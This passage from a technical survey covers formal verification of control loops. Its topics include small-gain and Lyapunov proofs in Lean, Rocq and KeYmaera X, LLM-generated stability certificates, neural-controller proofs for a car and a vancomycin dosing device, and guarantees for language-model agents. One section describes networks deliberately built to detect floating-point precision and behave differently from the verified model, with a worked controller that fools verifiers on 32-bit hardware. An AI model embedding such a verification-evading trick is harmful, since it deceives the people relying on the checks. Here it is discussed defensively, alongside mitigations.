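Doll and Shames also prove the small-gain theorem, which gave the earlier condition on how far the AI may stray from the ideal correction. Two systems feed into each other. The first receives a signal u₁ and returns G₁(u₁), and the second receives u₂ and returns G₂(u₂). Outside signals e₁ and e₂ enter as well:

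u₁ = e₁ − G₂(u₂)

u₂ = e₂ + G₁(u₁)

Write ‖u‖ for the size of a signal up to some time t, for instance its largest value so far. Suppose each system has a gain γ and a bias β that limit its output, so that ‖G₁(u)‖ ≤ γ₁·‖u‖ + β₁, and likewise for G₂. Then

‖u₁‖ ≤ ‖e₁‖ + γ₂·‖u₂‖ + β₂

‖u₂‖ ≤ ‖e₂‖ + γ₁·‖u₁‖ + β₁.

Inserting the second line into the first and moving the ‖u₁‖ terms to the left gives

(1 − γ₁γ₂)·‖u₁‖ ≤ ‖e₁‖ + γ₂·(‖e₂‖ + β₁) + β₂.

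If γ₁γ₂ is below 1, we can divide by 1 − γ₁γ₂ to bound u₁ in terms of the outside signals and biases. The same calculation bounds u₂. Collecting the ‖u₁‖ terms on one side is valid only if ‖u₁‖ is finite, so the theorem uses the norms of signals up to a time t rather than over their whole length.

In the backlog example, the first system is the backlog under the ideal correction of −0.5·x. Its input is the disturbance together with the AI's error, and that error is the output of the second system. The gains are the two factors from the earlier calculation, 2 and, with the gate in place, 0.2, so their product is 0.4. β₁ is the starting deviation and β₂ is 0. If the backlog starts on target, then 0.6·‖u₁‖ ≤ 3, so ‖u₁‖ is at most 5 and the deviation is at most 10, the same limit as before. From a starting deviation of 100, however, the calculation shows only that the deviation stays below 177,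 while the induction shows that it never exceeds 100. The small-gain theorem gives a looser bound because it uses only two numbers to describe each system.

Textbooks usually assume that the loop is well-posed, meaning that the two equations have exactly one solution for any outside signals. Doll and Shames drop this assumption by treating the loop as a relation, the set of all signals that satisfy the equations. Every member of the set obeys the bound. The theorem does not show that the set has any members, but a loop that runs in steps clearly has a solution, because each step computes the next state.

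### Differential equations and the gap in Lean

A differential equation gives only a rate of change, and its solution may not exist for all t ≥ 0. For example, dx/dt = x² with x(0) = 1 has the solution 1/(1 − t), which grows without bound as t approaches 1. Any claim about all t ≥ 0 therefore needs a proof that the solution exists for all t ≥ 0.

Mathlib contains the local existence theorem for differential equations, which guarantees a solution for a short time. When Doll and Shames wrote in July 2026, it had no global existence theorem. They report that nobody could therefore yet prove the stability of a fixed point of a differential equation in Lean without leaving a gap in the proof. Their library includes Lyapunov's theorem for differential equations and LaSalle's invariance principle, which its documentation, *Nonlinear dynamical systems & control theory*, uses to prove asymptotic stability.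 These theorems need the missing global existence result as an input.

An agent loop that runs in turns needs no separate proof that its path exists, because the rule for x(k+1) always produces a next state and Lean can define the entire path by recursion. Such a proof is needed if the plant keeps moving between actions, as a drone does when it falls while its controller computes. The function f in x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)) is then defined by solving a differential equation over one interval, and the proof must show that the solution exists for the whole interval.

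Affeldt, Ishiguro and colleagues (2026), in *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover*, proved in Rocq that a solution exists for all time if it stays in a compact set. If the solution existed only up to some last time, it would still be in the compact set at that moment, so the local theorem could restart it there and extend it, which is a contradiction. A Lyapunov function V can supply the compact set, because the state stays where V is at most its starting value. Existence for all time therefore often follows from the stability argument and is not available beforehand, so Affeldt and colleagues define stability over whatever period the solution exists.

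### Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and KeYmaera X

LaSalle's principle can prove convergence when a Lyapunov function V never increases but does not always decrease. For example, a pendulum with friction loses energy except at the instants when it changes direction, so its energy directly proves that the swings do not grow, but not that they die out. By LaSalle's principle, a state confined to a compact invariant set converges to an invariant subset on which V stays constant along each trajectory. Near its lowest point, the pendulum can keep its energy constant only by hanging still, so it must come to rest.

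Cohen and Rouhling formalised the principle in Rocq in 2017. Rouhling then applied it to a controller for an inverted pendulum, and this proof exposed errors in an earlier manual proof. They had to assume that the differential equation has solutions and that these depend continuously on the starting state. Affeldt and colleagues proved both assumptions for their application, a method that estimates which way is up for a humanoid robot. Showing that their Lyapunov function never increases took about 130 lines.

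Affeldt and colleagues prove that the estimation error converges either to zero or to a value at which the estimate points in exactly the opposite direction to the true vertical. They also prove that zero is stable. The engineers who designed the method showed on paper that almost every starting error leads to zero, but Affeldt and colleagues have not yet formalised the further mathematics this proof needs. The checked theorem therefore does not rule out an estimator that settles on the upside-down estimate.

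Jasim and Veres proved the small-gain theorem in Isabelle/HOL in 2017. According to Affeldt and colleagues, Isabelle/HOL also has a well-developed theory of differential equations, including how long solutions exist and numerical methods with proved error bounds, but no general library of Lyapunov theory. No single proof assistant yet has everything a control engineer would want.

KeYmaera X works differently. Its logic has differential equations built in, so a user can write stability as a single formula. Tan and Platzer (2020), in *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations*, express it as

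∀ε > 0 ∃δ > 0 ∀x (‖x‖ < δ → [x′ = f(x)] ‖x‖ < ε),

where the square brackets mean "at every moment while x follows the equation". From the axioms of the logic they derive a rule that reduces stability to a few conditions on a Lyapunov function v: that f and v are zero at the target, and that nearby v is positive and its rate of change is not.

These conditions are inequalities between real numbers. If they involve only polynomials, a known procedure can always decide them, and Tan and Platzer assume one is available. In practice, KeYmaera X passes the arithmetic to an outside program. Gleirscher and colleagues used the Wolfram Engine for their pendulum proof, so the trusted base includes that program as well as KeYmaera X's kernel. Using a different proof assistant does not necessarily remove the need to trust outside programs. Doll and Shames note that VeriDrone, which was built in Rocq,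 also leaves some proofs to SMT solvers.

The arithmetic procedure also cannot handle sines and cosines in general, so Gleirscher and colleagues replaced sin θ with θ and cos θ with 1 − θ²/2. Their theorem is therefore about a simplified pendulum. At a tilt of 30 degrees, θ is 0.524 radians while its sine is 0.5, an error of about 5%. A classical result implies that the original equation is also locally stable near the upright position, but this step is outside the checked proof, and the result does not establish how far from upright stability holds.

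### Hidden conditions

Mejari and colleagues also formalised a lemma from a standard textbook. According to the lemma, if noise e(t) passes through a filter and comes out as v(t), the inverse filter recovers e from v under certain conditions. Lean rejected one step of the printed proof, which changes the order of an infinite double sum without justification.

They found a counterexample to the lemma. Let e(t) = 2^(−t) and v(t) = e(t) − e(t−1)/2. Then v(t) is always zero, so the inverse filter returns zero instead of e. Most engineers would not call this e noise, because it grows without limit as t goes into the past, but the lemma did not exclude it. The lemma always holds for bounded noise, such as a disturbance of at most 3, and holds with probability 1 for unbounded noise with finite variance, such as a Gaussian disturbance.

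Claude Code, an AI assistant, helped write the Lean code. Mejari and colleagues reviewed the statements, which the kernel cannot check.

### Finding a certificate

To prove a loop stable or safe with these theorems, someone must first propose a suitable function. Checking a proposal is easier, and SMT solvers can often do it. To check that the backlog never leaves the interval from −10 to 10, we ask a solver for a counterexample, that is, numbers x, c and w with

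|x| ≤ 10, 0.3 ≤ c ≤ 0.7, |w| ≤ 3 and |(1 − c)·x + w| > 10.

The answer is "unsat", meaning that no such numbers exist. Since c and w are among the unknowns, the answer covers every action the gate allows and every permitted disturbance.

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, built a system that combines a language model, four SMT solvers and Lean. It takes a description of a loop and works as follows:

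1. The language model proposes a Lyapunov or barrier function and, where the loop needs one, a controller.
2. The software turns the proposal into a list of obligations, one for each condition of the relevant theorem.
3. It tests the obligations on several thousand sample states and rejects the proposal if any of them fails.
4. A router sends each remaining obligation to the solvers or to Lean. The solvers have 30 seconds to find a counterexample or rule one out.
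5. If the solvers reach no clear answer, the language model writes a Lean proof. When Lean rejects it, the model receives the error message, the goal that is still open and the names of relevant lemmas, and tries again, for up to six rounds or 15 minutes.

A counterexample or a failed proof goes back to the language model, which can make up to five proposals within 40 minutes. During a proof attempt, the model may write only the proof, not change the statement. An automatic audit rejects proofs with placeholders or added axioms.

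Cao and colleagues tested the system on 105 problems, 80 from the literature and 25 that they extended or constructed themselves. The goal was to establish stability, safety, an invariant set or a region from which the loop converges. The system verified 81 of the problems, compared with 57 when it used solvers without Lean and 60 when it used Lean without solvers.

They then took the 81 successful certificates and compared the methods of checking them:

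| Method | Polynomial systems (41) | Other systems (40) | Mean time per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvers only | 41 | 18 | 4 seconds |
| Lean only | 30 | 34 | 579 seconds |
| Both | 41 | 40 | 119 seconds |

The solvers alone left 22 certificates unresolved, all for systems with functions such as sines and cosines. Raising the time limit from 30 seconds to 15 minutes added only one success. The last row shows a perfect score because it covers only certificates that the combined system had already verified. Comparing 81 with 57 and 60 gives a fairer measure of what the combination adds.

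The language model repaired many more Lean proofs when it received detailed feedback. For 26 obligations whose first proof had failed, it repaired 21 proofs when given the structured error reports, 17 when given Lean's raw output and one when told only that the proof had failed.

The 24 unsolved problems may still be solvable. The system had no usable proposal for six of them before time ran out, and most of the others timed out during the Lean stage.

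This work is limited for agents because the language model works offline and each result covers one fixed controller that the system has written as a formula. Most of the benchmark's loops also have no random disturbances. To cover an unpredictable agent, the obligations would have to include its action as an unknown, as the backlog query does.

The printed theorem for stability in discrete time omits a necessary condition. It requires a continuous function V that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and never increasing. The earlier loop that sends x to 1/x meets these conditions but is not stable. The theorem is true if the loop's rule is continuous. Cao and colleagues report that Lean has checked all their theorems, so the Lean version presumably includes continuity or a similar condition. A user should check for that condition, because a gate that replaces invalid actions can easily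 make a loop discontinuous.

### A safety proof worked through

One of the problems has two state variables, x and y, and two controls, u and v, each of which must stay between −1 and 1:

dx/dt = y + u

dy/dt = −0.3·x − 0.2·(1 + cos x)·y − 0.1·x³ + v

The loop starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never enter the disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The language model proposed the barrier function

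B = 1 − x² − y²

and the controls u = −x/(1 + x²) and v = −y/(1 + y²). B is positive inside the unit circle and negative outside it, so the plan is to show that the state never crosses the circle. This gives four obligations.

The controls must stay within their limits, and they do because x/(1 + x²) always lies between −1/2 and 1/2. B must not be negative where the loop starts, and there it is at least 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. B must be negative in the forbidden disc. The point of the disc nearest the origin is about 1.83 away, so B is at most about −2.3 throughout the disc. The solver cvc5 verified the condition on the controls, and Z3 verified the two conditions on B.

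The last obligation is that B must be increasing wherever it is zero, so that on the unit circle the state always moves inward. Inserting the equations into dB/dt = −2x·dx/dt − 2y·dy/dt gives

dB/dt = 2x²/(1 + x²) + 2y²/(1 + y²) + q·x·y + 0.4·(1 + cos x)·y²,

where q = −1.4 + 0.2·x². None of the solvers settled this one. Z3 and Yices do not support the cosine. dReal does, but it needs finite ranges for the variables, and the problem allows the whole plane. cvc5 ran out of time. A person might have noticed that B = 0 already confines x and y to the range from −1 to 1, and dReal might then have succeeded, but the system passes on the obligation without rewriting it.

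The Lean proof bounds each term on the circle, where x² + y² = 1:

- Since x² is at most 1, the first term is at least x². Likewise the second is at least y², so together they are at least 1.
- q lies between −1.4 and −1.2, and x·y lies between −1/2 and 1/2, so the third term is at least −0.7.
- The cosine is never below −1, so the last term is never negative.

Altogether dB/dt is at least 1 − 0.7 = 3/10. The true minimum is about 0.83, but the proof only needs a positive number.

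The language model needed three attempts. The first cited a lemma by an incomplete name, and the second applied a lemma with the wrong syntax. The mathematical idea was sound from the start, so the error messages were enough to fix both problems.

### Almost satisfiable

dReal cannot always decide exactly whether a counterexample exists. Its answer "unsat" is exact. Its other answer, "δ-sat", means that a counterexample exists once the conditions are loosened by a small amount δ, which Cao and colleagues set to 0.001. For example, no real number satisfies x² ≤ −0.0005. But x = 0 satisfies x² ≤ 0.0005, so dReal may answer δ-sat. The answer neither proves nor refutes the original condition, and LLM2Cert sends such obligations to Lean.

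Lyapunov functions often cause this problem near the target, because V and its rate of change both shrink to zero there and any fixed tolerance eventually exceeds them. Many earlier tools therefore leave out a small ball around the target. This is usually a minor omission in continuous time, because a state that leaves the ball immediately enters the region where V falls, but in discrete time it can hide a serious fault. Suppose a loop halves every deviation of 0.01 or more but sends every smaller one to 100. With V(x) = |x|, the loop passes every check outside the ball but is unstable.

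Earlier tools had verified certificates for 19 of the benchmark's problems under their own conditions. Cao and colleagues confirmed 11 of these certificates under the exact conditions. The solver returned δ-sat for four of the other eight, so those four may still be correct.

### What a mixed proof rests on

In the worked example, solvers check three obligations and Lean's kernel checks one. LLM2Cert accepts a solver's answer of "unsat" without a proof that the kernel could check. The trusted base therefore includes Z3 and cvc5, which are large programs, and the software that translates each obligation into their input language. A proof entirely in Lean would require trusting only the kernel, the definitions, and the facts about the real system that every such proof assumes. A single error is enough to undermine the result, so if Z3 had returned a wrong answer about the forbidden disc, the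 kernel's check of the cosine obligation would not have made the loop safe.

The solvers settled 253 of the 296 obligations across the 81 verified problems. In 52 of these problems, they settled every obligation, and Lean contributed only the general theorem that connects the obligations to stability or safety.

The whole proof can often be done in Lean, but it takes longer. Within the time limit, Lean alone verified 64 of the 81 certificates, taking almost ten minutes each. A team could use solvers while searching for a certificate, since it may discard many candidates, and then prove the final one again in Lean. For the worked example, that would mean three more short proofs, each about a line by hand.

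## Neural network controllers: joining a network proof to a system proof

A solver can prove a bound on every output of a small enough neural network, as in one of the earlier models of the backlog. That bound covers only the network, so a theorem about the loop also needs a proof about the plant. The two proofs usually come from different kinds of program.

### Splitting the proof in two

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, write the whole system as W(S(N)). N is the network, S is the ordinary software around it, and W is a model of the physical world. To prove that the system has a safety property Φ, they look for a property ψ of the network and prove two things:

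1. ψ(N)
2. for every function f, ψ(f) implies Φ(W(S(f))).

Together, the two parts prove Φ(W(S(N))). The second part covers every function with the property ψ, so its proof doesn't use the network's weights. For the backlog, ψ(f) means that |f(x) + 0.5·x| ≤ 2 whenever |x| ≤ 100. Φ could be that a backlog starting within 100 of its target always stays within 100 of it, and the second proof is then a short induction. If the team retrains the network, it only has to redo the first proof.

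Separating the network proof from the system proof suits the available tools. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest networks verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons, while specialised solvers could handle up to millions. But those solvers work on a single pass through the network and can't do an induction over time. Other automatic tools analyse the network and the plant together, step by step, but their guarantees rarely extend beyond a few hundred steps, whereas an induction covers every step.

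Vehicle is a framework for joining the network proof to the system proof. The user writes the property ψ once, in a small specification language, and Vehicle translates it into a penalty for training the network, queries for the solver Marabou, and a statement for a proof assistant. Engineers who write these three versions by hand must rely on their own judgment that all three mean the same thing.

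### A car in a crosswind

The first example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide. A crosswind pushes the car sideways, and a network corrects its sideways velocity using the current and previous sensor readings. Write p for the car's distance from the centre line, v for its sideways velocity, w for the wind, s for the reading and e for the sensor error. Then

w(k+1) = w(k) + shift

p(k+1) = p(k) + v(k) + w(k+1)

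s(k+1) = p(k+1) + e(k+1)

v(k+1) = v(k) + f(s(k+1), s(k)).

The wind shifts by at most 1 per step and the sensor error is at most 0.25. The aim is to prove that |p| never exceeds 3. The network must satisfy

|f(s, s′) + 2s − s′| < 1.25 whenever |s| ≤ 3.25 and |s′| ≤ 3.25,

where s is the current reading and s′ the previous one. In other words, its output must be close to −2s + s′.

To see why this is enough, write the network's output as −2s(k) + s(k−1) + r, where |r| < 1.25. The position equation for the previous step gives v(k−1) = p(k) − p(k−1) − w(k). After inserting both into the equation for p(k+1), the old positions cancel, leaving

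p(k+1) = r − 2e(k) + e(k−1) + (w(k+1) − w(k)).

The first of the four terms is below 1.25 in size and the others are at most 0.5, 0.25 and 1, so |p(k+1)| < 3. The induction works because a car that has stayed on the road has produced only readings of at most 3.25, so the condition on the network applies at the next step too. If the car starts at rest on the centre line with no wind, it never leaves the road.

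The four limits add up to exactly 3, which leaves no slack. With a sensor error of up to 0.3, the network would have to meet a limit of 1.1 instead of 1.25, and meet it for readings up to 3.3.

The 2024 paper calls the example a toy scenario, and its model makes other assumptions that favor the car. It limits how fast the wind changes but not how strong it gets, so the car may need an unlimited sideways velocity to compensate. The network can also command a velocity change of almost 11 in one step, and the model assumes the car can carry it out. The model also treats the car as a point with no width.

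The network itself never receives metres. Software first rescales each reading from the range −4 to 4 to the range 0 to 1, so that 3.25 becomes 0.90625. Vehicle therefore has to translate ψ before it can query Marabou. One of the two queries asks whether any permitted inputs a and b give an output y with

y + 16a − 8b ≥ 5.25.

The other checks the lower limit in the same way. If neither has a solution, the network satisfies ψ. Few engineers would recognise that this inequality is about the road, so a mistake in a hand translation could easily go unnoticed.

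### How the network enters the proof assistant

Daggitt and colleagues proved the car's safety in Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, an industrial prover that financial firms use. All four proofs represent the network as a function with the right number of inputs and outputs, without its weights, and assume that this function satisfies ψ.

| Prover | Form of the assumption | Can detect a changed network file |
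|---|---|---|
| Agda | unproved function, with a call to Vehicle for its property | yes |
| Rocq | axiom | yes |
| Isabelle/HOL | assumption of a named context | no |
| Imandra | axiom | no |

Vehicle stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the network file, with Marabou's result to detect changes to the network. If someone retrains the network, the hash no longer matches and the proof fails until Marabou has run again. In Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, the team has to keep track of whether the network has changed since it was verified.

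The kernel thus checks that ψ implies safety, but relies on Marabou to establish ψ. The trusted base also includes Vehicle, which has about 60,000 lines of Haskell for training and solver queries alone. The developers proved in Agda that the translation into solver queries is correct. They argue on paper that the translation into the provers is correct, assuming that Vehicle's type checker works.

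If Marabou is wrong about a network, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to that network. It would be worse if no function satisfied ψ, because false claims would then be provable, as with the mistyped |w| ≤ −3. One function that satisfies ψ is enough to rule this out, and for the car, −2s + s′ does so with r = 0.

It would be better for the solver to supply a proof that the prover can check. Some neural network solvers can already produce proofs, and Imandra has a verified checker that can import them from tools such as Marabou. Connecting this to Vehicle is future work. In Isabelle/HOL, the user could then replace the assumption with a theorem about the actual network.

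### A device that doses vancomycin

In the second example, a network sets doses of the antibiotic vancomycin based on the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The drug level changes continuously between doses, so the proof needs calculus. Daggitt and colleagues believe this is the first proof in a general-purpose proof assistant that a continuous system with a neural controller stays safe for unlimited time.

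They use a one-compartment model, which treats the body as a single volume of blood. A dose D that the patient receives at time 0 contributes the concentration

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V·(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

where V is the volume of blood and kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. The contribution rises to a peak at time ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and falls from then on. With the paper's values, V = 10, kₐ = 4.5 and kₑ = 3.5, the peak comes after about 0.25 time units and is about 0.0415·D.

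The total must never exceed a limit, here 30. The proof assumes that doses are far enough apart for each to reach its peak before the next one. When the device gives a new dose, all the earlier contributions are therefore already falling. The total afterwards can be no higher than the current concentration plus the new dose's peak, which gives the condition on the network:

current concentration + peak of the new dose ≤ 30.

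At a concentration of 20, for example, the network may give a dose of up to about 240. This bound is cautious, because the existing concentration will have fallen by more than half by the time the new dose peaks. Induction on the number of doses then shows that the total never exceeds the limit.

The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long. It uses a real analysis library to find the peak and show that the earlier contributions fall. Marabou accepts only linear conditions and can't calculate exponentials, so its queries contain fractions just above or below the true values, such as 0.4149 and 0.415 for e^(−kₑt) at the peak. Rocq proves that these fractions are valid bounds. The network has two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 neurons, and about 9,100 parameters. Daggitt and colleagues trained it with Vehicle's penalty for breaking ψ, then verified it with Marabou.

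The theorem is about overdoses in this model, and several assumptions limit what it shows about a real patient. The model simplifies the body to one well-mixed volume, and more detailed models exist. The training data were simulated. Marabou's result covers adults aged 18 to 89 who weigh between 50 and 100 kilograms, and only one set of values for V, kₐ and kₑ. The Rocq argument holds for any positive values with kₐ ≠ kₑ, but a patient with different values requires a new Marabou run. The model also assumes that the device measures concentration without error. If the true concentration is 20 and the device reads 18, the same rule permits a peak of up to 32.

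The condition that Marabou checked is slightly weaker than the one that the main theorem assumes, because Daggitt and colleagues adapted it to suit how Marabou handles strict inequalities. In the Rocq file that Vehicle generated, the condition requires only that the dose be below 0.001 when the concentration is above 99% of the limit. At a concentration of exactly 30, such a dose could raise the bound to 30.00004, a difference no patient would notice.

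### How a solver bounds a network

Suppose a network with two hidden neurons controls the backlog:

u = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.49·ReLU(−x).

ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. We want to prove that the error u + 0.5·x stays between −2 and 2 for every x between −100 and 100.

Interval bound propagation passes ranges through the network one operation at a time. Both neurons have outputs between 0 and 100, so u lies between −50 and 49. Adding 0.5·x, which lies between −50 and 50, puts the error between −100 and 99. These bounds are correct but too loose to be useful, because the method treats u and x as independent even though u is negative exactly when x is positive.

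Linear bounds retain some of this connection. Over the range −100 to 100, ReLU(x) lies below the line 0.5·x + 50 and above any line a·x with a between 0 and 1. ReLU(−x) has the mirror-image bounds. To find the largest possible error, we use the lower line for the first neuron and the upper line for the second:

u + 0.5·x ≤ −0.5·a·x + 0.49·(−0.5·x + 50) + 0.5·x = (0.255 − 0.5·a)·x + 24.5.

Choosing a = 0.51 removes x and leaves 24.5. A similar calculation gives a lower bound of −25. The range is now about a quarter as wide, but still too wide.

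The third method splits the problem where the neurons switch on and off. If x ≥ 0, the second neuron outputs 0 and the error is 0. If x ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the error is 0.01·x, which lies between −1 and 0. So the error never exceeds 1 in size. The one-step bound becomes |x(k+1)| ≤ 0.5·|x(k)| + 1 + 3, and the long-run limit is 8.

One split was enough here because both neurons switch at x = 0. In general, each neuron that can be on or off may double the number of cases. The dosing network has 192 hidden neurons, so checking every combination would take about 6·10⁵⁷ cases. Solvers use bounds to discard most combinations without examining them, but exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and the computing time of every known method still rises steeply for the hardest networks.

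### Checking an outside verifier in Lean

As with Lyapunov functions, finding good bounds is harder than checking them. A verifier might try thousands of slopes before choosing a = 0.51, but a checker only has to confirm that 0.51 lies between 0 and 1 and repeat the calculation once. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to avoid trusting the verifier's search.

TorchLean also addresses a problem that Vehicle's assumptions leave open. The same network may exist as a Python program, an exported file and GPU code, and each conversion can change it slightly. A converter might add a layer's constants along the wrong axis of a table of numbers. The output would look plausible, and the verifier could prove a bound on the wrong network. TorchLean defines the network once in Lean, as a graph of operations with fixed mathematical meanings. Its tools for running, differentiating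 and bounding the network all refer to this definition.

An outside verifier submits a certificate that lists bounds for each operation in the graph. The checker recomputes each operation's bounds from the bounds on its inputs and rejects the submitted bounds if they are tighter. If the certificate for the two-neuron network claimed that ReLU(x) is at most 90, the checker would reject it, because the input can reach 100. For the interval method, George and colleagues proved in Lean that bounds which pass these checks contain the network's true values.

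However, "checked by Lean" has a weaker meaning here than in the earlier proofs. In the benchmark runs, the checker is a compiled program that uses the processor's floating-point arithmetic, which Lean's kernel can't examine. On 30 problems about networks that recognise handwritten digits, TorchLean's interval method proved none and its linear bounds proved 6. An outside verifier found bounds for 13, but those count as TorchLean results only once the checker has repeated them.

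### Learned Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function can be a network too. The backlog's V(x) = |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which takes two neurons. For plants with many variables, where nobody can guess a suitable formula, engineers can train one network as the controller and another as V. They search for states where V does not fall, retrain on those states and repeat. When they find no more, they use a verifier to try to prove that none exist.

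TorchLean's version of this proof divides a region of states into boxes. On each box, bound propagation gives ranges for V and its rate of change. The checker then tests whether V is non-negative and falls at least as fast as a fixed rate ρ. No box that contains the target can pass, so the target again needs a separate argument. The proof also needs a sublevel set of V that fits inside the region. Otherwise the state could leave the region while V was still falling, and the proof would no longer apply.

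George and colleagues ran the search for bad states with networks of width 100. It took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean's exact model of 32-bit arithmetic, some 80,000 times slower. They also computed an upper bound of about 0.187 on the training loss over a small box. These results demonstrate the workflow but do not prove stability for a particular plant. For now it makes more sense to search with ordinary tools and use Lean for the final check, which is one of the arrangements they propose.

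TorchLean relies on the GPU code, the Python script that imports network files and, for some functions such as exponentials, an external numerical library, without proving them correct. It includes a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic, but the user has to test or prove that a particular processor and compiler behave like that model.

### When rounding breaks the guarantee

Most network verifiers prove statements about real numbers, while the deployed network runs on floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this difference to efficiently find inputs for which the results of two verifiers were wrong.

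One response is to make the verifier round its bounds outward so that they contain the exact answer. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this still leaves a gap, because the bounds are correct for the network as defined on paper, but the deployed network rounds its results and so computes a different function. For example, (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 1 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit, where 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. The order of operations also matters. In 64-bit arithmetic, (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ is 0, while (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 is 1. GPUs add numbers in parallel, so the order may vary between runs.

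An attacker can exploit this. Suppose someone supplies a backlog controller that computes

u = −0.5·x + 100·(1 − d), where d = (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴.

In exact arithmetic, d is 1, so the last term is zero and the controller is ideal. The proof about the real-number network is correct, but on a 32-bit processor d is 0, so the controller adds 100 tasks at every step and the backlog settles around 200 above its target.

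Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or order of the arithmetic in this way and change their behaviour. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Using exact arithmetic inside the verifier would not help, because the verifier would still analyse the wrong function. The experiment does not show how often ordinary trained networks go wrong, because these networks were built to deceive. Still, a buyer should not rely on a real-number proof for a network from an untrusted supplier.

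For an honestly trained network, an engineer can leave a margin for rounding error. For example, the engineer could verify the car's network against a limit of 1.24 instead of 1.25, which would leave a margin of 0.01. Someone must still prove that the rounding error stays below 0.01 on the actual hardware. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a promising alternative, because its rounding errors have known bounds. The backlog's gate would also stop the attack, because it tests the number the processor produced. At x = 0 the correction should be 0, so the gate would replace the output of 100.

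### How far this is from a language model

The dosing network has about 9,100 parameters. The language model in Tacheny's rewriting experiment, which is small by current standards, has 8 billion, about 880,000 times as many. Solvers have verified properties of networks on their own with up to millions of neurons, but this doesn't mean that anyone has proved a loop stable with a controller of that size. Proof assistants are further behind. Daggitt and colleagues note that earlier attempts to represent trained networks inside a prover supported only 3 kinds of operation, while the file format of PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, has about 3,500.

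The other obstacle is stating ψ, and faster solvers would not remove it. The car's network takes two numbers and returns one, so an inequality can describe what it must do. A language model takes and returns text, and according to the 2024 paper, Vehicle is hard to apply to language because there is no clear criterion of correctness.

The two-part argument can still work if N is the language model and the gate together. In the backlog example, ψ would be the gate's rule. The first half of the proof then becomes a proof about a few lines of ordinary code, and the second half is the induction from the previous section.

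## Language model agents: proving the loop around the model

Nobody can yet verify a large language model's weights, so proofs about language model agents cover the software around the model and must hold for every output the model might produce. The value of such a proof depends on which actions the software allows and whether people can specify the harmful ones in advance.

### Choosing defences from a fixed list

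*Stable Agentic Control*, by Kerri Prinos and seven co-authors, comes closest to a classical stability proof for a language model agent. It deals with security operations centres, the teams that guard organisations' computers. These teams run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records what each computer does and can block suspicious programs, and they have to keep adjusting its policies as attackers adapt. In the paper, a language model chooses the adjustments.

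The model works through deterministic tools, which always return the same output for the same input, and selects actions from finite catalogues. The software enforces these catalogues where the tools return their output, so any action outside them has no effect.

The tools also do the calculations that a language model might get wrong. Some work on the attack graph, a map of the steps an intruder could take to move from one machine to the next. Another updates the defender's beliefs by Bayes' rule as sensor data arrive, and another finds the best move in a Stackelberg game, in which the defender moves first and the attacker picks the best reply.

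The order of moves matters because the intruder can respond to the defender's changes. Suppose an intruder has two routes, with expected payoffs of 6 and 4 after accounting for the chance of failure. The intruder takes the first, so the value of the game, which is the intruder's expected payoff, is 6. If the defender hardens that route until its expected payoff is only 2, the intruder switches to the other route and the value falls to 4. A tool that ignored the switch would calculate a drop from 6 to 2, which is twice the actual improvement.

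### A Lyapunov function with two terms

The Lean proof in *Stable Agentic Control* establishes controllability, observability and input-to-state stability (ISS). Controllability means that some sequence of actions can bring the state where the controller wants it. Observability means that the controller can work out the state from its sensors, which give uneven information in this setting. The ISS result treats an intelligent attacker as the disturbance. The proof uses a composite Lyapunov function, which combines several measures, and contains no uses of `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing step.

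An invented example shows why one measure may not be enough. Let P be the attacker's expected payoff and U the defender's uncertainty about the network, and suppose that each round follows

P(k+1) = h·P(k) + 0.2·U(k) + w(k)

U(k+1) = 0.1·P(k) + 0.5·U(k).

The agent chooses h from a catalogue of three hardening actions, with values 0.4 (the strongest), 0.6 and 0.8. The attacker's new moves add w, which lies between 0 and 3. Uncertainty raises the payoff because a defender who knows little hardens the wrong machines. A successful attacker also makes the network harder to read.

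Even without an attack, neither quantity works as a Lyapunov function. From P = 0 and U = 10, the payoff rises to 2. From P = 10 and U = 0, the uncertainty rises to 1. But their sum V = P + U satisfies

V(k+1) = (h + 0.1)·P(k) + 0.7·U(k) + w(k) ≤ 0.9·V(k) + 3,

so V ends up at no more than 30. The weights need care. With V = P + 3·U, the factor on P would be h + 0.3, which is 1.1 for the weakest action, and the proof would fail.

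### Why the theorem covers any controller

The last inequality used only h being at most 0.8, so it holds for every permitted choice in any order, as the backlog's bound does. *Stable Agentic Control* has two corollaries of this type. One extends the certificate to any controller that chooses from the catalogue, and the other to any adversary that chooses from its own catalogue. Finite catalogues make such results practical because a proof can cover the entries one by one.

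For the same reason, the theorem gives a good controller and a poor one the same guarantee. Suppose w is 3 in every round of the invented example. An agent that always takes the strongest action brings V to about 6.4, and one that always takes the weakest leaves it at 22.5, but the guarantee is 30 for both. Improving the guarantee means shortening the catalogue. Without the weakest action, V(k+1) ≤ 0.7·V(k) + 3 and the guarantee drops to 10, but the agent has no mild option for a server that strong hardening would disrupt.

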